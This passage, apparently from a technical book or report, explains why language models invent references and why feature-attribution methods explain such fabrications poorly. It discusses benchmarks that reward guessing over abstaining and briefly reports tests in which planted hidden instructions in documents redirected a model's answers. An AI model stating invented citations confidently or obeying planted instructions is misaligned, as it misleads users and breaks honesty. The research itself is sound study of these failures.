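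Suppose, for example, that a model has memorized the birthdays of half the people it is asked about and gives all 365 dates equal probability for the rest. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the threshold is 1/364. The model judges every date correctly for the people whose birthdays it has memorized. For the others, each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects the right date along with the wrong ones. Half the dates in the test are right, and half of those belong to people whose birthdays it hasn't memorized, so its error rate in judging is 25%. The calibration gap is zero, so the bound is 2 × 0.25 − 1/364, or 49.7%. The model writes a wrong date 49.9% of the time.

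The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. The model gives each error it wrongly accepts a probability above 1/E, but that error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. For wrongly rejected valid statements, the argument depends on calibration. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. Few of these statements are valid and each gets at most 1/E, so nearly all of this probability goes to errors. Valid statements have half the probability in the test that they have in real text, which again gives a factor of two.

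A model could avoid every error by saying "I don't know" about the unfamiliar people. But real text gives dates for these people, so the calibration gap would rise to 0.5 and the bound would no longer require any errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

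Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it penalizes them for giving real text a low probability. If a model had a calibration gap, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by one factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would reduce the penalty, and training should find such a simple improvement. Later training can undo the calibration, as happened with GPT-4.

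The once-seen bound is a special case of the new result. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that the right answer to an unseen question does not affect training. We can therefore treat that answer as drawn at random after training, so the model's judgments about it are right only half the time on average. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size is 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 0.2 points with ten billion.

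Models can also make errors because they are poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues describe an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must be wrong at least half the time, however often the sentences appear in training.

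### Why references are an awkward case

Fabricated references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the once-seen bound gives little reason to expect them. Kalai and Vempala point out that people publish papers to advertise their work. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes, so the training text should mention it more than once unless it is very recent. Kalai and Vempala conclude that hallucinating titles is not statistically necessary, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. The 2026 article likewise attributes these hallucinations to poor models, noting that a neural network is less reliable than a database of the titles it was trained on.

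The claim that papers get several mentions is doubtful for obscure work. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, collected 1.92 million papers and found that 36.9% had at most two citations. For a sample of 6,048 papers, they searched two open collections of training text (6.1 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens) for each title together with its first author. The average number of matches was near zero for papers with up to four citations. The search is sensitive to capitalization and punctuation, so it probably missed some mentions. An average also doesn't show how many papers appear exactly once.

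The bound for references as a whole could be low even if many obscure papers appear only once, because it depends on these papers' share of mentions, not their share of papers. Suppose that 37 of every 100 papers get one mention each and the other 63 get 50 each. Only 37 of the 3,187 mentions, or 1.2%, are then of once-seen papers, which is far below the fabrication rates in experiments. On a niche topic, however, half of all mentions might be of once-seen papers, and a calibrated model would then fabricate about half its references. Once-seen papers could therefore explain much of the fabrication on obscure or very new topics, but probably not on well-covered ones.

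Models also make mistakes about papers that the training text must have mentioned many times. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 matched no real paper. The more-cited half of the references was more accurate, but the model reproduced records almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,200 citations. It recalled titles and first authors more easily than journals and page numbers. This is a small sample from one field, but it suggests that a few mentions are not enough for a model to learn a reference.

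Niimi also gives an example of a chimeric reference, which seems to mix parts of several real ones. A model could produce such a mixture if it had stored parts of records without the links between them.

Zhong and colleagues found more direct evidence that models store information they fail to produce. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked for the authors. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate, which counts both wrong and missing names, was above 98% for every model. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt gave the models no option to decline, so these rates may overstate how often they would give false names if they had one.

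GPT-4o then had to pick each paper's correct author list from four options. Even for the least cited papers, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. It may have got some of these right by matching names to a subject, without any memory of the paper. When the researchers made the wrong options harder to rule out by swapping in a real collaborator of the first author, the score dropped but stayed far above chance. The model had therefore probably learned something about many of these papers, so lack of exposure to them does not adequately explain its errors.

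### Too little memory

Limited capacity explains why a model might fail to retain information about a paper, but not why it invents a reference instead of giving no answer. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show mathematically why the best use of limited memory can result in high confidence in false information.

In one theoretical setup, a model must tell a limited set of known facts from a vast number of plausible falsehoods. Everything outside the set counts as false, so the model never has to guess about facts it has not seen. Storing each fact in full would take too much memory. The model can save memory by storing a short code for each fact and accepting any claim whose code matches a stored one. It then accepts every real fact, but also a few false claims that happen to have the same code as a real one.

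Guo and Li prove that the most efficient strategy produces the same pattern of confidence. If training penalizes errors in the usual way, the best model gives all facts one high confidence score, gives the same score to a fraction q of the falsehoods, and gives zero to the rest. It needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts one falsehood in 1,024. If there are a million plausible false references for each real one, it accepts about 977 false ones for each real one. With 20 bits, it accepts about one, and no finite amount of memory brings this to zero as the number of falsehoods grows without limit. Asking the model to answer only when it is confident would not help, because it is equally confident about the facts and the falsehoods it accepts.

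Guo and Li's argument is partly a criticism of the earlier theory. They argue that if hallucination came only from guessing about unseen facts, a model could avoid it by declining whenever it had not seen the answer. In practice, models allowed to decline still state falsehoods confidently and also refuse questions they could answer.

In one experiment, Guo and Li trained a small language model to recognize 10,000 ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In another, they trained one to recognize 10,000 random numbers. The models used their memory nearly as efficiently as the theory allows, storing 14% to 22% more information than the minimum for their error rates. But the models only classified numbers and did not generate any. A model that wrongly accepts a false reference would plausibly also write it, but these experiments did not test that.

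### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. They could also train models to say "I don't know" when asked for a paper they cannot recall, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 1% chance of being right averages 0.01 points from a guess and zero from "I don't know", so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little credit, but may score an abstention below an answer with factual errors.

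They show the effect with SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost one point, it would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini would score −0.05.

When a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

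They tried this on SimpleQA with four models, and also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice, then checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table gives average scores without and with this check:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | One-point penalty, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | One-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
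| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the ordinary setting, the check reduced Grok 4's wrong answers from 47% to 15%, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty raised the scores even without the check, which shows that the models responded to it. But they were still overconfident. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

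The accuracy gains when the rule was stated are less impressive than they look because they come from a different method. The instructions told the models always to guess, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers.

The experiment shows that the scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It does not show that scoring caused the models to hallucinate, since the researchers did not train any model under the new rules. SimpleQA also doesn't ask for lists of references, but the incentive would be the same for a literature request if graders gave no credit for declining. That incentive is consistent with the finding that 26 models declined only 1.7% of requests for a biomedical reference.

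### The choice of a particular title

All these results concern a rate across many outputs. The bounds add up the probability of every false statement, so they would not change if a model swapped the probabilities of two false references. Guo and Li explicitly assume that relabelling the claims makes no difference to their analysis.

The theory helps explain why a model asked about a thinly covered topic might write some false reference, as in the nap example. Like a measured fabrication rate, it does not explain why the model chose "Lindqvist" or 2017. Kalai and Vempala's example of a calibrated model picks its falsehoods at random from everything it has not seen, and still hallucinates at close to the predicted rate. Real models are far more selective. Their invented titles echo the request, and their invented author lists often include prominent researchers. The theory cannot explain these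 patterns because it makes almost no assumptions about the prompt's wording or the network's internal workings.

Statistical theory also cannot identify the cause of a single fabrication. A paper seen only once in training, a partly stored record or a tendency to guess could each have led to the nap reference, and we cannot tell which did from the overall rate.

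## Formal analysis: why feature attribution does not carry over to generated text

Fabrication rates and statistical bounds do not explain why the nap reference names Lindqvist rather than somebody else. Feature attribution deals with one output at a time, so it seems better suited to that question. But it was built for models that make one prediction from one fixed input, which is not how a language model writes a reference.

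### A classifier over tokens

A simple argument suggests that the difference hardly matters. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, argues in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that a language model is just a classifier. It takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Those tokens are the classes, and GPT-5 has about 200,000 of them.

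In Molnar's example, the input is the eight-token question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", and the model gives the token "No" a probability of about 36%. To explain this token, one can treat "No" as the class, switch the question's tokens on and off, record the log probability of "No" each time, and compute Shapley values as for the refused loan. To explain the next token, one adds "No" to the input, leaves it switched on, and repeats the procedure. A six-token answer gives a table of 8 × 6 = 48 shares.

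The argument is correct for a single step. The input is complete before the step begins, the output is the probability of one token, and the vocabulary lists all the alternatives. At the start of the answer, attribution can come close to what the user wants to know. The model could begin with "Lindqvist" or with "I", as in "I don't know of such a study", and Shapley values could show which words in the request made the surname more likely.

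The user wants an explanation of the whole reference, but feature attribution explains each token separately. If the request has 20 tokens and the reference has 60, the result is a table of 1,200 shares, with one column for each token of the reference. Even if every column is accurate, the table does not explain why the reference matches no paper, because only the combination of tokens is false.

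### One title, three contracts

Molnar's procedure never removes the tokens the model has already written, and gives them no credit for the next one. This is a choice, since those tokens are part of the input and strongly affect what comes next. A different procedure could give "vocabulary", the fourth word of the invented title, some credit for the fifth word, "retention".

Nguyen argues that the answer depends on what one wants to explain, and that an attribution means little until somebody states this. An attribution contract is a statement with five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

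- **Score:** the number to divide up, such as the log probability of a token.
- **Conditioning:** the text that stays in place while other text is switched off.
- **Output:** the token or passage to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, here one token after another.
- **Eligible features:** the pieces of text that can receive a share.

Most of these choices are obvious for a classifier, but not for the invented title "Afternoon naps and vocabulary retention in adult learners", where they change the result. The made-up probabilities below show how.

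Suppose one can switch off three pieces of text: "afternoon naps" in the request, "remember new vocabulary" in the request, and the title so far, "Afternoon naps and vocabulary". Everything else stays in place, including the authors and the year. Suppose also that "afternoon naps" in the request never affects the probability of "retention", which depends on the other two pieces as follows:

| Pieces present | Probability of "retention" |
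|---|---|
| Neither | 1/512 |
| "remember new vocabulary" only | 1/32 |
| Title so far only | 1/8 |
| Both | 1/2 |

The change is easiest to count in doublings, or base-2 logarithms. Going from 1/512 to 1/2 takes eight doublings. If the phrase from the request is added first, it contributes four doublings and the title so far contributes the other four. If the title so far is added first, it contributes six and the phrase contributes two. The averages are three for the phrase and five for the title so far. This is next-token attribution, in which both the prompt and the generated prefix can receive credit.

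Prompt-only attribution holds fixed the part of the title already generated. The probability then rises only from 1/8 to 1/2, and the method attributes both doublings to "remember new vocabulary".

Whole-span attribution explains the entire title and divides its log probability among the words of the request. Suppose the title's probability, which was 1 in 20 in the earlier example, falls to 1 in 5,120 without "remember new vocabulary", 1 in 81,920 without "afternoon naps", and about 1 in 5.2 million without either. Together, the two phrases double the probability 18 times. Averaging over the two orders in which the phrases can be removed attributes 11 of these doublings to "afternoon naps" and 7 to "remember new vocabulary".

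| Contract | "afternoon naps" | "remember new vocabulary" | Title so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, "retention" | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Prompt only, "retention" | 0 | 2 | Stays in place | 2 |
| Whole span, full title | 11 | 7 | Stays in place | 18 |

The model, the request and the method are the same in every row. The rows are also consistent with each other, because the log probability of the title is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The title's 18 doublings are therefore the sum of the prompt-only totals for all its tokens, including the 2 for "retention". Adding up the relevant columns of Molnar's table would give the shares for the whole span.

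The request helped to produce the earlier words of the title, which then helped to predict "retention". The whole-span row gives "afternoon naps" the largest share. A reader who sees only the next-token row might take it to explain the whole title and conclude that the model made up the title mostly from its own earlier words, and that the mention of naps in the request played no part. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

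Nguyen illustrates the same mistake with a summary that contains an invented name. Attribution for the name gives most of the credit to the words before it in the summary and little to the source document, so a developer concludes that the document played no part. To test that conclusion, the developer would have to explain the whole invented passage, assign credit only to the document's words, and keep the summary before the passage in place.

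Crediting the generated prefix is sometimes correct. The DOI suffix in the nap reference contains "2017" because the year already appears in the prefix, so next-token attribution would correctly point to the year. Prompt-only attribution could give the request almost no credit for the same token, because changing the request would leave the year in place.

Nguyen also argues that many methods that look like rivals do not conflict, because they work under different contracts. Checking the contracts is useful before comparing two methods, but it does not settle every disagreement. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently, as they did in the example of the smaller of two numbers. The five elements also leave out the baseline, although changing it changed every share in the loan example.

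### Taking a word out of the request

The bank could replace the applicant's debt with a typical applicant's debt, but a request has no typical word to replace "naps". Deleting the word leaves "whether afternoon help adults remember new vocabulary", which is ungrammatical. Replacing it with "walks" gives a sensible request, but the result then explains why the model wrote about naps rather than walks. Molnar makes the same point about replacing one place name with another, which makes the sentence plausible but changes what the shares mean.

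Researchers use different stand-ins. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) uses a padding token, which normally fills unused space in an input. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the token that marks the end of a text. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) uses underscores, which indicate that something is there but hidden.

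None of these baselines is a natural choice for most language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to predict the next token never learns to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper presents a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. Because this model sees the mask throughout training, the mask is a reasonable baseline for Integrated Gradients.

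The problem already arises with classifiers. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied classifiers on six text datasets. They argue that removing words creates inputs unlike any in the training data, so the explanations partly reflect accidents such as the model's random initial weights. They propose changing how the classifier is trained, which does not help someone who wants to explain an existing model.

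Generation adds a complication because a model that receives a damaged request may ask what the user meant instead of giving a reference. This would lower the probability of every title, including the nap title. The share for "naps" would then combine the effect of losing the topic with the effect of breaking the sentence.

### Scoring the old text or writing a new one

When the bank changes an application, its model gives another score on the same scale, but when a user changes a request, a language model writes a different text. If the user replaces "naps" with "walks", the model might invent a paper called "Walking and word learning in adults", by different authors. Somebody has to turn this change into a number, and there are two main ways to do it.

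One option is to keep the original reference and re-score it. The researcher gives the model the changed request followed by the original reference and records the probability of each token in the reference, a technique known as teacher forcing. Nguyen's whole-span contract requires this, since generating a new text would change the output it is meant to explain.

The other option is to let the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, convert both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how similar the lists are. Goethals and colleagues run a classifier on each new answer to check for some property, such as toxic language. They mention that one could also check for fabricated content, but they did not test this.

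These approaches can give opposite results for the same word. Suppose the model invents a reference in 55 of 100 answers to the original request, and equally often when "walks" replaces "naps". Re-scoring would make "naps" look crucial, because the original title is very unlikely without it. Checking new answers for fabrication would show that the word has no effect on how often the model invents references. Re-scoring explains why the title is about naps, but the user wants to know why the model made up the paper.

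Measuring similarity has a different weakness, because a real reference and an invented one on the same topic and in the same format are very similar texts. If changing the request made the model cite a real paper instead of an invented one, the measured difference might be very small.

Long outputs also have too many alternatives to list, whereas a classifier can report the probability of every class. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible texts of 60 tokens, and a model's answers include only a handful of them. Enouen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that all existing methods of this kind needed the user to specify the candidate outputs in advance. Their solution treats each input token as a voter and each answer as a candidate, and credits a token when adding it raises the probability of the answers the model has generated.

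That makes the calculation possible, but the question "why this reference?" still has no obvious alternative to compare the reference with. The alternative could be a real paper on naps, another invented paper, or "I don't know of such a study". The word "study" in the request might make any reference more likely than an abstention without making the Lindqvist paper more likely than a real one.

### Random answers

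A model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same request. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and a classifier rated some of the stories as positive. If a negative story is followed by a positive one after "horrible" is removed, the removal may not be the reason, because repeating the original prompt could produce the same change. They therefore look for words whose removal moves an average over many answers past a chosen threshold. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, although many stories remained negative. If they had required negative stories to be very rare, they would have found a different explanation or none.

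Shapley values are appealing because they come with guarantees, but the proofs assume that the same input always gives the same value. Naudot and colleagues worked out what happens to three of these guarantees when that assumption fails.

The first is that the shares add up to the total change. With two pieces of text, A and B, the shares are

A: ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

B: ½ [v(B) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(A)].

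When the shares are added, v(A) and v(B) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave v(A and B) − v(nothing). But if the model writes a fresh answer each time the formula uses v(A), and the two answers score 0.8 and 0.6, the v(A) terms no longer cancel and the sum is off by half their difference, or 0.1.

Storing the answer for each subset and reusing it solves this problem, because v(A) then has one value and the shares add up exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can give users a distorted impression, since the stored answers don't show how much the model's output varies. Another run would store different answers and give different shares. Averaging several answers for each subset reduces the noise, but if the averages are recomputed from new answers each time, the shares may still not add up exactly.

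The other two guarantees, equal shares for equal effects and no share for no effect, still hold when the model's answers are random, but only for measured effects. If the word "please" makes no difference to the probabilities of the model's answers, the answers with and without it will still differ by chance. Its measured effect is then not exactly zero, so it can get a share, and storing the answers does not prevent this. The guarantees are therefore mathematically valid but offer a user little protection, and Naudot and colleagues say they do not claim that the conditions are likely to be met in practice.

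Re-scoring avoids these problems. The probability of a given text after a given request does not depend on a random draw, so the usual proofs apply. However, the result explains the wording of one answer, not whether the model tends to fabricate.

### A million subsets

A request of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and an exact Shapley value needs a score for each. Unless these scores are stored, the calculation repeats them for each token, which raises the number of calls to 2²⁰ × 20, or about 21 million.

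Naudot and colleagues examine two cheaper approaches. Leave-one-out removes one token at a time and ignores all other combinations. A sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighboring tokens at a time, with the rest of the request in place, and then averages each token's shares over the windows that contain it. Both sacrifice some of the guarantees:

| Method | Calls for 20 tokens | Shares add up | Equal effects, equal shares | No effect, no share |
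|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answers | 20,971,520 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | 1,048,576 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three tokens | 144 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | No | Yes | Yes |

Leave-one-out attribution overcounts when the output depends on a combination of words. If the model gives a reference only when the request contains both "study" and "naps", removing either word eliminates the reference. Each word then gets full credit, so the scores add up to twice the total effect.

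In practice, people estimate Shapley values by scoring a random sample of the subsets. Molnar estimates that explaining even one output token takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studied models that take both images and text, used 1,500 subsets. The sampling method satisfies the Shapley rules on average, but in the paper's tests it did not satisfy any of them exactly, partly because the tests were noisy.

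Writing a reference takes a model many more runs than re-scoring one that already exists. To write a 60-token reference, the model runs 60 times in sequence, once per token. To re-score an existing one, it can process all 60 tokens in a single run, because they are already known. For all the subsets of a 20-token request, re-scoring takes about 1 million runs and writing takes 63 million. If each subset needs 100 new answers to average out the randomness, writing takes 6.3 billion runs, while re-scoring still takes 1 million. The computation per token is similar, so a run that re-scores 60 tokens takes more computation than a run that writes one, but processing tokens in parallel is much faster than processing them one at a time.

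Enouen and colleagues found a way to reduce the computation needed to generate answers. Their program stores every answer the model has given and checks in one run whether the model would give any of them again. The model writes a new answer only if it would not. This works well for questions about a document, where most versions of the input lead to the same few short answers. It would probably help less with fabricated references, because Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5's invented titles hardly ever recurred between runs, and changing the request would make them vary even more.

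Methods that re-score can need very few runs. Liang and colleagues propose one that runs the model forward twice, once with the original request and once with the chosen tokens masked, and then uses one backward pass to divide the difference among those tokens. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds no runs, because it records which parts of the input the model attends to while it writes. Leave-one-out needed 16 to 41 extra runs per question on the same material. The amount of computation alone is therefore no longer a good reason to reject feature attribution for text, though scores that take little computation still have to be tested for faithfulness.

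### Limits that classifiers already had

Even if all these problems were solved, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would keep a weakness they also have with classifiers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) considers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

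Such shares don't show what would happen if a feature changed, although people often use them to predict this. In the loan example, income's share of +12 is based on comparing an income of 48,000 with the typical 35,000, so an applicant can't infer from it that earning a little more would raise the score further. Income could have the same share in a model whose score rises steadily with income, even beyond 48,000, and in one whose score peaks at 45,000 and then falls. Under the second model, a raise would lower the applicant's score.

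Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen if the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, and if the baseline includes values some way from the actual input. For any share and any behavior near the input, they can construct a model that has both. Now take any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviors, such as "rising" and "falling". Its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting one behavior, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of recognizing the other. The theorem is

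specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit. Without further knowledge of the model, a user therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance.

This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

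They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing it by running the model many times. This can take many runs even for a simple question, but the answer comes with a guarantee. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided its output cannot change too abruptly.

The theorem is about features that vary continuously, such as income, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with many separate values. It is less clear what counts as a small change to a word, but the same limit applies. We could not infer from a large share for "naps" whether asking about "siestas" would make the invented title more or less likely.

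These impossibility results, the arbitrary baseline and the exponential number of subsets would all remain if a language model wrote only one token. They affect Molnar's classifier over tokens as much as a credit model, so it would be unfair to present them as peculiar to generated text. Generation adds further problems because outputs become inputs, texts change with the request, and there is no list of alternatives. A clear contract and re-scoring address much of this added difficulty.

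### What the request cannot account for

Contracts and re-scoring do not help if the cause is somewhere else. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, adapted LIME and Shapley values to replies in a conversation. They require the shares of the prompt x for a reply y to add up to approximately

log P(y | x) − log P(y),

where P(y) is the probability of the reply without the prompt. The shares divide up the difference that the prompt makes. They do not explain P(y) itself, which comes from what the model learned in training.

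For a fabricated reference, the part that whole-span attribution leaves unexplained can be much larger than the part it explains. In the made-up example, the two phrases from the request raised the probability of the title from about 1 in 5.2 million to 1 in 20, a factor of about 260,000. If the model had picked eight tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the probability of this title would have been 1 in 10⁴⁰. The increase from there to 1 in 5.2 million, a factor of about 10³³, comes from the model's knowledge of English and of how titles look, together with the text that stayed in place. Whole-span attribution divides up only the factor of 260,000.

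Attribution can explain more when the prompt contains the material for the answer. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a passage mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and a question asks about "the author of the play". Both names are in the prompt, so attribution can show how the passage supplied the candidates and how the wording of the question favored one of them. If a model took a wrong name from a document, the same method might show which sentence it came from.

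In closed-book generation, the prompt may contain nothing of the kind. The nap request does not include the name Lindqvist, the year 2017 or a journal title. A complete method will still assign the request's words shares for "Lindqvist", because the shares must add up to the difference the request makes to the model's output. Perhaps "naps" would get the largest share because the model associates that surname with sleep research. That share would be accurate, but it would not explain where the association came from or why the model used it to invent a paper.

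A correct reference to a real paper on naps could easily produce the same pattern, with "afternoon naps" and "vocabulary" getting most of the credit for the title. The mathematics does not require the shares for a real reference to differ from those for an invented one. They may differ in practice, but only experiments can show whether they do.

By Molnar's argument, then, one can compute a valid attribution for every token of the nap reference. These attributions would show how the model used the preceding words, but not why its weights made a nonexistent paper by Lindqvist and Oyelaran a likely continuation.

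## Tests of attribution methods rebuilt for generated text

Several research groups have adapted feature attribution to models that write text. Most of their methods explain answers based on supplied documents by scoring how much each part of the documents influenced a given part of the answer. Researchers call this context attribution. Each method defines attribution in its own way, so scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

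### Removing sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, treat each sentence of the documents as a feature. Their method is a relative of LIME and has five steps:

1. Choose a statement in the model's answer.
2. Remove a random set of source sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half. Leave the question and the earlier part of the answer in place, and record the probability p that the model gives to the original statement.
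3. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and therefore suit a linear formula better than a probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 times.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many small ones to zero. The weights are the scores.

Such a small number of runs is enough because most statements depend on few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the source had 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it at least doubled or halved the statement's probability. For 95% of statements, at most 11 source sentences were relevant when the model summarized news, and at most six when it answered questions.

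Suppose a user gives a model these four sentences and asks for a short summary and a reference for further reading:

1. In a trial of 60 adults, those who napped after lunch remembered more new vocabulary.
2. Those who stayed awake had forgotten a third of the words by evening.
3. The researchers recorded sleep with wrist sensors.
4. The sleep laboratory opened in 2009.

The model writes "Napping after lunch helps adults remember new vocabulary" and adds the invented paper by Lindqvist and Oyelaran. Four sentences have only 16 subsets, so one can run them all. The table shows five of them, with made-up probabilities:

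| Sentences kept | Probability of the summary | Probability of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.88 | 6.0 in 100 million |
| 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 6.1 in 100 million |
| 2 and 4 | 0.05 | 5.9 in 100 million |
| 3 and 4 | 0.02 | 6.0 in 100 million |
| None | 0.02 | 5.9 in 100 million |

The summary's log-odds are −4 with no sentences. Sentence 1 adds 5 and sentence 2 adds 1, so their scores are close to 5 and 1, while sentences 3 and 4 get zero. If the reference's probability stays between 5.9 and 6.1 in 100 million for all 16 subsets, its log-odds vary by at most about 0.03, so all four sentences get scores of zero or very close to it.

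### What a score near zero means

The scores show that the four sentences did not supply the reference. If one of them had cited a paper by Lindqvist, removing that sentence would have made the name much less likely. The request and the summary help to explain why the title is about naps and vocabulary, but ContextCite leaves both in place, so the scores do not measure their effect. The names must come from something the model learned in training, which ContextCite does not examine either.

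A score near zero does not show that a statement is false. In one of the randomly chosen examples in the appendix to *ContextCite*, the model was asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented. It correctly answered the Liberal Party, but the highest score of any sentence was 0.04, and a sentence that mentions "Askin and the Liberals" scored zero. By comparison, a sentence about a fraud case in another example scored 34.

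This may be because the model knew the answer from training, or because the article repeated it so often that removing half the sentences made no difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn about both. Removing the whole article would help tell them apart, because the answer would become much less likely only if the model needed the article.

Like other prompt-only attributions, ContextCite can miss indirect influence. Suppose a document gives a man's birth year and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may attribute none of the second sentence to the document, because the year is already in the answer. In the nap example, the four sentences could likewise have influenced the reference through the summary.

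### Deletion tests and planted causes

To test ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the ranking of random deletions by effect. They used two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and similarity in meaning. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

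Deletion tests suit ContextCite particularly well, since it learns to predict the effects of deletion. A more independent test is to plant a cause and see whether the method finds it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used documents containing hidden instructions that changed the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first in 90 of the 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 85% to 90% of cases for Phi-3-mini, depending on the type of attack.

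ContextCite appeared to fail in one case where it was probably correct. The researchers had planted text in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the model refuse to summarize it. ContextCite instead gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text.

The method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. Later approaches need less. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes first using a smaller model to discard unimportant sources, which removed half of all sources but kept 90% of the important ones. Li et al. (2026), in *Attributing Response to Context*, measure changes in the model's output distribution without fitting a formula, and report better accuracy with less computation than earlier methods.

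### Comparing answers instead of probabilities

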